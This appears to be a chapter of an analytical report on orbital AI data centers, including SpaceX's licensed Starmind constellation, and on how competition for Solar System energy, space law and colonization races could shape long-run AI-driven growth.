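Ward argues that launch is a one-time cost and that hardware with few moving parts can run for decades. A longer life would spread the launch cost over more years, but the hardware's later years are worth less. If computing per watt keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, a new chip will do more than five times as much work per watt after five years, and the price of computing will probably have fallen steeply.

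Orbit could be worth a higher price to a company that can't get power at all. Chips that wait a year for a grid connection lose about \$6,700 of their value per kilowatt. If orbit avoided that wait, the break-even price for the lighter satellite at \$5,000 per kilowatt would rise from \$200 to about \$870. But orbit also has to be compared with ground sites that run on their own solar panels and batteries, which avoid the grid without a launch.

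### What flies and what is planned

Little AI hardware has been put in orbit so far. In May 2025, a Chinese project called the Three-Body Computing Constellation launched 12 satellites that together perform about $5\times10^{15}$ operations a second, comparable to a few H100s. Its backers plan 2,800 satellites. The American startup Starcloud put a single H100 in orbit in November 2025. By comparison, the world's stock of AI chips is now equivalent to about 38 million H100s.

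No Starmind satellite is operating yet. SpaceX's chief financial officer said in September that the first would launch in 2027, while in its May filing for a stock market listing the company expected to begin deployment as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. Google announced in 2025 that it would launch two test satellites by early 2027.

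Other companies have only plans. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) reports that Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, is still waiting for permission to launch its own orbital data centers. According to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the Secure World Foundation, which studies the safe use of space, lists nine companies with such plans, five of them American.

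### What the license allows

On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, approved most of SpaceX's application for Starmind. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* explains that the license is for backup radio links, which SpaceX would use to track and command satellites if their laser links failed. SpaceX must not interfere with other users of the same frequencies.

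The approval also doesn't show that the satellites would work or make money. Báo Mới's *Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind triển khai một triệu trung tâm* (2026), a detailed Vietnamese account of the order, reports that the FCC declined to consider arguments about cooling and economics because they fall outside its authority over radio.

The order, number DA 26-1273, sets four deadlines, and missing any of them would void the license. The table shows how much power the satellites would supply to their chips by each date.

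| Deadline (November 25) | Satellites in operation | At 120 kilowatts each | At 175 kilowatts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | 0.00012 GW | 0.000175 GW |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW | 17.5 GW |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW | 87.5 GW |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW | 175 GW |

SpaceX asked the FCC to waive all deadlines, then accepted these in October. The license lasts 15 years from the first satellite. If that satellite flies in 2027 or 2028, the license will expire within about three years of the last deadline.

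A more immediate restriction concerns the disposal of old satellites. Air resistance removes a dead satellite from an altitude of 550 kilometers within a few years, but at 1,000 kilometers that can take a century or more. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for the two altitude bands below 600 kilometers, where dead satellites would burn up in the atmosphere. Before using the four higher bands, SpaceX has to apply to change its license and submit a final debris plan, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). SpaceX wants to move some of the higher satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun.

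Nearly all of Starmind depends on this second approval. The Russian article *Орбита не резиновая* (2026) reports that SpaceX plans 998,240 satellites in the four higher bands. If that is right, only 1,760 of the million would go in the lower two, and they would supply 0.2 to 0.3 gigawatts, less than a third of New Carlisle's power. SpaceX couldn't meet even the 2035 deadline without permission to use the higher orbits.

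### Objections from astronomers and rivals

The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject the plan. It argues that Starmind's satellites would look brighter than smaller ones and stay visible for more of the night, and that heat from their computers would interfere with infrared telescopes. The FCC holds that effects on astronomy are outside its jurisdiction. For optical telescopes, it relied on SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation, but the society complains that the license doesn't formally require this (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars*, 2026).

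Amazon and the satellite operator Viasat also filed petitions against the plan. Amazon called it a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". OpenAI's Sam Altman has questioned whether Starmind could provide meaningful AI capacity. Amazon and OpenAI compete with SpaceX, so their doubts are weak evidence by themselves, but the number of satellites Starmind needs gives them some support. SpaceX has just over 11,000 Starlink satellites in space, seven and a half years after it began launching them in large batches. Starmind would need nine times as many by 2035, and each would be larger.

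Collisions are a more serious concern. About 17,000 satellites are in orbit now, and a million would be 59 times as many. If satellites moved at random, the number of close approaches would grow with the square of their number, or about 3,500-fold. This overstates the danger from working satellites, which one operator can space out and steer, but it is more relevant to satellites that fail. If 1% of the million failed above 600 kilometers, 10,000 uncontrolled objects would cross the paths of the rest. The FCC said its rules don't limit how many satellites may share similar orbits, and it declined to set a limit through a single licensing decision.

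### How many rockets it would take

If Starship carries 100 tonnes per flight and a 175-kilowatt satellite weighs 1.75 to 3.5 tonnes, launching the first 100,000 satellites by late 2035 would take 1,750 to 3,500 flights. SpaceX would then have to launch another 500,000 in the two years between the last two deadlines, which would take 12 to 24 flights a day, not counting replacements. If satellites last five years, replacing a fifth of the full network each year would take 10 to 19 flights a day for as long as it operated.

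Launch capacity is already scarce at today's much smaller scale. A Vulcan rocket failed on November 15, destroying 40 of Amazon's satellites. SpaceX paused Falcon 9 flights from Florida for at least six weeks from October 20 to make room for Starship. Tom Stroup, president of the Satellite Industry Association, said that computing in orbit could easily take up all available launch capacity.

Putting data centers in orbit doesn't remove the need for local permission either, because people near the launch site would hear a rocket every hour or two. The Federal Aviation Administration is responsible for the environmental effects of launches, so Starmind would need its approval for thousands of flights a year.

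The energy needed for launch is a smaller obstacle. Starship burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane per flight, which holds as much energy as the satellites on board would generate in two to four months.

### What orbit changes about timing

SpaceX plans to build data centers much faster on the ground than in orbit. It aims to have 5 to 10 gigawatts on the ground by 2027, while the license requires 12 to 17.5 gigawatts in orbit by 2035. The IEA's central projection implies that the average power use of the world's data centers will grow by about 11 gigawatts each year until 2030.

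If power for AI on the ground grows 25% a year from 10 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as the IEA's projection suggests, it will reach about 93 gigawatts ten years later. Satellites that met the 2035 deadline would add 13–19% to that. With compute growing 1.8-fold a year, that would put the industry about two and a half to three and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise be. By the same reasoning, the full constellation would put it seven to ten months ahead in 2040. Both estimates assume that SpaceX keeps to a schedule unprecedented in spaceflight.

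That is probably too late to affect when AI research becomes fully automated, which Davidson and Houlden assumed would happen around 2030. Whitfill and colleagues forecast slower progress, with AI completing month-long tasks in 2033, but even that is two years before the license requires SpaceX to operate more than one satellite. SpaceX could move faster than its license requires, but launches would probably still cost too much before the mid-2030s.

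Orbital data centers matter more if transformative AI arrives late, especially if the delay results from states closing their grids and communities refusing new sites. The last 500,000 satellites would add 30 to 44 gigawatts a year, about three to four times the yearly growth the IEA expects for all data centers until 2030.

Even then, orbit would ease only the shortage of power and the difficulty of getting permission to build. Satellites need the same processors and memory as racks on the ground, from the same factories, so each chip sent into orbit leaves one fewer for data centers on the ground. As long as memory limits how many chips the industry can make, moving some of them into orbit adds nothing to the world's compute. It helps only if the chips would otherwise sit unused for lack of electricity.

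Satellites could contribute much more to growth after transformative AI arrives. If automated factories doubled their output every year, after five years they could make 32 times as many rockets and satellites, and a dozen flights a day would no longer seem extraordinary. Data centers on the ground would multiply just as fast at first, so orbit would gain a lasting advantage only once land or waste heat began to limit the ground sites. Waste heat becomes a serious problem at 1,200 terawatts, which is more than 6,000 times 175 gigawatts.

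## Competition for energy and matter beyond Earth

Machines that orbit the Sun far from Earth add nothing to the planet's waste heat, so the 1,200-terawatt limit doesn't apply to them. They are limited instead by the Sun's total output, about 380 trillion terawatts. Earth intercepts roughly one part in 2.2 billion of it. Growing from using all the sunlight that reaches Earth to using the Sun's entire output would take 31 doublings, or 31 years if industry doubles every year and 31 weeks if it doubles every week.

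People use far less energy than Earth receives, so the full distance from today is longer.

| Energy use | Growth from today | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 60-fold | 6 |
| All the sunlight Earth intercepts | 8,700-fold | 13 |
| A thousandth of the Sun's output | 19 billion-fold | 34 |
| The Sun's whole output | 19 trillion-fold | 44 |

To catch all of this light, machines would have to surround the Sun with orbiting solar panels, called a Dyson swarm. If the panels weighed 100 grams per square meter, like Binder's plastic film, a complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun would weigh about $2.8\times10^{22}$ kilograms. That is a twelfth of the mass of Mercury but 12 times the mass of the asteroid belt. Builders who used only asteroids could still catch almost 200 million times as much sunlight as reaches Earth. A shortage of material would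 therefore prevent only the last few doublings of the sunlight they capture, although this estimate leaves out the factories and everything the panels would power.

Weekly doubling is less plausible in space than on Earth because the distances are greater. A fuel-saving trip from Earth to Mars takes more than eight months. If every new machine had to travel for a year before it started work, a one-week doubling time would lengthen to about three months, according to the formula for construction delays in the section on automated industry, and 31 doublings would take eight years. Factories that had everything they needed on one asteroid could avoid most of this delay. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) assumes slower machines and estimates that mining Mercury for the material to build a Dyson swarm would take 31 years, with nearly all of it mined in the last four.

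### Growth beyond the Sun

Exponential growth can't continue among the stars, because nothing travels faster than light. After $t$ years, an expanding civilization can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of $t$ light-years, and the volume of that sphere grows as $t^3$. Its doubling time is

$$t\,(2^{1/3}-1)\approx 0.26\,t,$$

so it gets longer as the sphere gets bigger. A century after departure, the reachable volume takes 26 years to double, and after a thousand years it takes 260. Growth slows further once the sphere is thicker than the disk of the Milky Way, since there are few stars above or below it.

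MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that we could reach at most about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. Going from the energy of one star to the energy of all of them would take 70 more doublings, or 16 months at one doubling a week. But even at 99% of the speed of light, reaching most of those galaxies would take about 30 billion years. The Solar System is therefore the last place where energy use could grow a billionfold within a human lifetime.

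### How a temporary lead could become permanent

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could dominate the others without attacking them. He gives two arguments, which he calls speculative.

One concerns growth on Earth. If AI and robots can do all the work, a larger economy can build more of them and may grow faster as a result. The simplest version is

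$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is output at the start and $k$ is the same for everyone. Suppose one country begins with 60% of world output and doesn't trade with the rest, who trade freely among themselves. When its economy has grown tenfold, it has 86% of world output, and when it has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%.

A country that starts with less than half of world output would lose this contest, because the others could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. The United States now has about a quarter. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take it past half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He finds fairly convincing the objection that followers can copy what the leader has to invent. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad.

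Even if the leader did pull ahead, its lead might not last, because technology must eventually reach its limits. The leader would then stop growing while the others caught up. But if the leader has 90% of world output and takes 90% of the Solar System's energy before then, the others could match its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbors. Russia no longer has that advantage, but it still has most of the land.

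The comparison supports the claim that a country can keep what it takes. It is weaker support for the claim that one country could take nearly everything, because other empires were expanding at the same time.

### Whether the first to arrive gets more than its share

Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the Solar System or more than 90%. If it got 60%, the expansion would make existing inequality permanent without increasing it.

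A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose two equally large rivals build solar panels around the Sun, both double their panels at the same rate, and neither interferes with the other. If one starts $h$ years earlier and the doubling time is $d$ years, its share when the panels have covered the Sun is

$$\frac{1}{1+2^{-h/d}}.$$

| Head start | Doubling every year | Every three months | Every month |
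|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 51% | 56% | 67% |
| 6 months | 59% | 80% | 98% |
| 1 year | 67% | 94% | 99.98% |

If equipment doubles every year, a one-year lead falls well short of dominance, but if it doubles every month, a six-month lead would be decisive. A late starter can also catch up by starting with more equipment. If the first mover begins with \$500 million of equipment, a rival that starts four years later needs \$8 billion to match it at yearly doubling, which many governments could afford. At a doubling every three months, the rival would need \$33 trillion.

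The advantage of moving first depends on both fast machines and a long head start, which may not occur together. Anyone able to build self-copying factories on an asteroid could also build them on Earth, and every country with that technology would see that waiting was ruinous. If industry could double every month, a country that waited a year would forgo as much growth as an ordinary economy achieves in centuries. A long head start is more likely if rivals lack the technology, or if they are busy with a contest on Earth while someone else goes to space.

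Secrecy could also create a gap, but a swarm could be hidden only while it was small. A company could present the early stages as ordinary asteroid mining, and thin panels millions of kilometers away would be hard to see. Even a swarm that caught only a billionth of the Sun's output, still 30 doublings from completion, would give off more heat than the whole Earth. Nobody today has anything close to an automated factory in deep space, and developing one would be hard to keep secret because it would probably take a program larger than Apollo.

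Earth's gravity gives the first mover in space less protection than it might seem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an established industry in space would hold the "upper ground", because followers would still have to escape Earth's gravity. Escaping takes only about 17 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilogram, worth less than \$2 at ordinary prices. Rockets are expensive for other reasons, and automated factories would make them much cheaper. The upper ground would matter more in a war, because whoever was already in space could shoot at rockets launched from Earth.

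Latecomers could also build closer to the Sun and shade the first mover's panels. At half the distance, a swarm needs only a quarter of the panel area to catch the same light. But a thin panel that radiates from both faces would reach about 67 °C at Earth's distance and over 200 °C at half that distance, which is too hot for ordinary solar cells. The advantage would go to whoever had the most heat-resistant design, which might not be whoever arrived first. The first mover might also treat the shading as an attack.

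Davidson deliberately sets aside military intervention, which may be the most important omission. Countries that expected to be left with almost nothing would have a strong reason to attack early, while the leader's space industry was still a few launch sites and factories that missiles could destroy. The leader could try to prevent this by sharing the resources or credibly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty. Either the threat of attack or the leader's promise would push the outcome back toward dividing resources in proportion to each country's strength.

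Making a lead permanent seems easier than enlarging it, because permanence requires only that each country keep what it has taken. A first mover would get much more than its share only if industry in space doubled within a few months and nobody else responded in time.

If a country did get far ahead on Earth first, space would add less to its dominance. In the growth formula above, an economy with 60% of world output reaches 97% by the time it has grown 60-fold, which is about when waste heat becomes a problem. It would then need the Solar System's resources only to keep its lead.

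### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids and leaves open

The main law on these questions is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article II, outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation" by sovereignty claims, use, occupation or any other means. The treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and requires governments to authorize and supervise their companies' activities in space.

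The Outer Space Treaty doesn't specify who owns material removed from an asteroid. A 2015 US law gives American companies the right to keep and sell what they extract, and the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles promoted by the United States, state that extraction is not in itself national appropriation, which the treaty bans. Other governments and lawyers dispute this reading. Japan and the United States have both brought back asteroid samples and kept them with little objection, but returning well under a kilogram for research is a weak precedent for mining a whole asteroid.

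The law on sunlight is even less settled. Every solar-powered spacecraft collects it, and no one has claimed that this is illegal. A swarm of solar panels would collect so much that little was left for anyone else. A critic could call that appropriation "by means of use" under the Outer Space Treaty, while the owner could reply that each panel is just another satellite. William MacAskill notes in *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty, and that the United States takes a very permissive view.

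Enforcement is weak too. A country can leave the treaty by giving one year's notice, so the other members would have a year to respond. Industry that doubles every year would only double in that time, but industry that doubles every month could grow 4,000-fold.

MacAskill suggests agreeing now on restrictions that would take effect later, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments may accept such rules more easily before the rules restrict anything they want to do. But the restrictions would have to take effect early enough, because an economy that doubles every year grows from 1% to 100% of the size of Earth's in almost seven years, and one that doubles every month does so in less than seven months, which is less time than most treaties take to be ratified. MacAskill also proposes adding a clause to new space laws that would make travel beyond the Solar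 System conditional on international agreement. The clause would meet little resistance today because nobody is planning such a trip, but it might not survive once somebody wanted to go.

A clear law could help even without a court to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if seizing exclusive control of resources in space plainly violated international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

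### Whether superhuman AI needs energy from space

If superhuman AI needed more energy than Earth can supply, it could not be developed until industry had expanded into space. The prospect of claiming resources in space could also lead rivals to develop AI faster, but if those resources lose little value over time, there is a case for going slowly.

The claim that AI needs resources from space to become superhuman has the least support. If chips on Earth used all 1,200 terawatts, they could perform about $2\times10^{34}$ operations a year at the efficiency of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That is 40 million times the number used to train Grok 4, and two million times the $10^{28}$ that Davidson and Houlden assume for the first AI able to automate AI research. Even if their figure were a million times too low, Earth would still have enough energy.

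In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse think it fairly likely that AI will match the best human researchers within a decade or two. They may be too optimistic, but their forecast doesn't rely on energy from space.

Human brains provide independent evidence of how much thinking is possible within the heat limit. Each brain runs on about 20 watts, so all eight billion together use about 160 gigawatts, less than 1% of the energy people use for other purposes. Human brains produced all of science and industry on that much power or less. AI chips may never be as efficient as brains, but even if they were a thousand times less efficient, they could do as much thinking as all of humanity without exceeding the heat limit.

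In a well-known estimate from a 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra calculated that repeating the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history would take about $10^{41}$ operations. Chips running at Earth's heat limit would need five million years to do this, while chips powered by the whole Sun would need about eight minutes. Superhuman AI would have to wait for large-scale computing in space if repeating evolution were the only way to produce intelligence. But this was the highest of several estimates in Cotra's report, and language models already do much of the work of skilled programmers after training on less than a hundred-trillionth as much computation.

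Transformative AI doesn't need resources from space, since a tenfold larger economy would fit comfortably on Earth. The Sun's output affects how far growth can go afterwards. MacAskill points out that an agreement not to seize space resources would lower the eventual plateau of industry by about nine orders of magnitude, but wouldn't delay anything industry could achieve on Earth.

### Whether the prize makes rivals hurry

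Losing a race is worse if the loss is permanent. In the model of haste from the section on competition, enmity measures how bad a team considers a rival's success, and more enmity makes every team less careful. A company that expects to catch up in two years has only moderate enmity. A country that expects to be shut out of the Solar System forever might consider losing almost as bad as a disaster, and accept nearly any risk to avoid losing.

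The strength of this incentive depends on what people want the resources for. Divided equally among eight billion people, the Sun's output would give each person 48,000 terawatts, or 2,400 times what all of humanity uses today. Anyone who wants even an extremely luxurious life would be satisfied with a tiny fraction of that and would have no reason to gamble for more. MacAskill makes a similar point about sharing power, arguing that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

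This argument doesn't work for people who care about relative power. A state with a thousandth of its rival's energy could be very rich and still defenseless. The argument also fails for anyone whose goals have no limit, such as creating as many happy lives as possible. For them, twice the energy is worth twice as much, so a guaranteed 80% of the energy is worth no more than an 80% chance of getting all of it.

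Space resources do not appear to be driving the AI race now. Companies compete for customers and for research leads of a few months, and governments mostly discuss chips and weapons. MacAskill complains that the relevant parties don't take proposals for governing space expansion seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years is extremely unlikely. As long as they think so, space resources can't motivate them much. The incentive to compete for those resources would grow quickly if automated factories began to multiply on Earth.

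An agreement to limit physical growth would be easier to check than a limit on software, because rockets and factories are visible. MacAskill hopes that such an agreement could work as a repeated game, in which each side cooperates because the other can retaliate later. This works only if retaliation comes in time. If industry doubles every year and a country needs three months to detect cheating, the cheater's industry will have grown by about 19%. If industry doubles every month, it will have grown eightfold, and the other country may no longer be able to retaliate.

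### What waiting costs

The case for patience starts from an argument about the lives lost to delay, which seems to favor haste. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, could support. It has about $10^{13}$ stars. If each star's energy could power $10^{42}$ operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes $10^{17}$, the supercluster could support $10^{38}$ people at once. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about $10^{29}$ possible lives. Even if only biological humans counted, with ten billion around each star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

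This looks like an overwhelming reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Bostrom argues that it is really a reason for safety. Suppose the resources will remain usable for $T$ years. A delay of $D$ years loses a fraction $D/T$ of their value, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the chance of extinction by $p$ is therefore worth a delay of up to

$$D=pT.$$

Galaxies last for billions of years. If we count only one billion, lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. A ten-year pause would be justified if it lowered the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

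The conclusion follows only for people who add up welfare across everyone who might ever live and who don't discount the future steeply. It also depends on a delay reducing the risk. If a pause had no effect on safety, or let a more reckless group get ahead, the same reasoning would count against pausing.

Armstrong and Sandberg's work supports the idea that settlement can wait, because it suggests that settlement would require little. They use what they call exploratory engineering, which means designing machines that known physics allows but nobody can build yet. They note that an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. They assume that a self-copying machine, including its AI, could weigh 30 grams, with 500 tonnes as an upper limit. A launcher in the Solar System would accelerate the probes, so they would need to carry only enough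 fuel to slow down at their destination.

| Speed of probe | Launch mass with antimatter | With nuclear fusion | With nuclear fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 0.08 kg | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 80% | 0.2 kg | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | nearly 500 times the mass of Earth |

In "Eternity in Six Hours", Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching probes toward every reachable galaxy would take about six hours of the Sun's output. Ten billion fission probes of 35 tonnes each, one for every reachable galaxy in MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, would weigh about as much as an asteroid seven kilometers across. These figures depend on machines far beyond present engineering. The most speculative part is the 30-gram self-replicating machine each probe would carry, and the launch mass rises in proportion to that machine's weight. With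 a 500-tonne replicator, a fission probe would weigh over 500 million tonnes.

If launching takes few resources and little time compared with the journey, starting a century later makes almost no difference to how much of the universe a civilization eventually reaches, though it can greatly affect who gets there. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, partly because a cloud of dust would destroy anything that arrived at close to the speed of light. If so, the first settlers could keep their systems indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard analysis of the question, and fiction about interstellar war usually assumes that attacking is easier.

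But a faster probe can overtake one that left earlier. A probe at 80% of light speed takes 1,250 years to travel 1,000 light-years, and one at 99% takes 1,010, so the faster probe could leave more than two centuries later and still arrive first. This is a reason to improve the probes before launching them, and to use the Sun's energy before settling other stars. A head start of a few years matters only between rivals whose probes already travel close to the speed of light.

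### People alive now

Bostrom's calculation gives a very different result if only people alive today count. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superhuman AI could end aging and disease, that share of people would lose their chance of a much longer life with each year of delay. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of about 16 months, compared with 10 million years if future people also count.

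Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that if only existing people count, speed and safety both matter, and neither always comes first. In a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence, he examined what people alive now stand to lose from delay. Even if only they count, a delay can be worthwhile. A one-year pause that lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 8% would save more of today's people than would die because of the delay.

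The interests of living people are a stronger reason to speed up medicine than to rush to take over the Solar System. Curing diseases requires research and clinical trials, and Earth has enough energy for both. Living people would need distant resources soon only if astronomical amounts of energy kept improving their lives. Bostrom thinks this might be possible, for instance if they could greatly expand their minds, but Bill Gates doesn't seem vastly happier than people with far less money.

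### What a colonization race rewards

The argument for waiting assumes that someone can decide for everyone. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson considers the case where many independent groups spread outward and nobody can decide for them all. The groups at the frontier will then be those whose behavior got them there first, so selection determines how the frontier is used, whatever most people would have preferred.

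An example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose stars are ten light-years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light, so each hop takes 20 years. Builders spend 100 years developing each system before they send out new ships, and racers spend only ten. The racers' frontier moves four times as fast. After 3,000 years, the racers have reached 1,000 light-years and the builders 250, so the racers reached over 98% of the settled volume first, even if they began as a small minority.

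Racing also wastes resources. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion probe that travels at 80% of light speed instead of 50% needs about 670 times as much launch mass. Going from 80% to 99% multiplies the mass by another 90 million or so. A civilization with no rivals would have little reason to use that much mass to arrive slightly earlier. Rivals might do it every time, because whoever arrives second gets nothing. They could burn much of what they had set out to claim.

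Selection needs many generations of independent settlers. If probes fly directly from the Solar System to each galaxy, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, there are few intermediate stops at which faster groups can pull ahead. Settlers might also keep to fixed instructions, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI could preserve a set of values unchanged for a very long time. But a group with orders to develop each system slowly would still lose the unclaimed systems to any group without such orders, so an agreement would have to cover everyone able to launch and be in place before the first launch.
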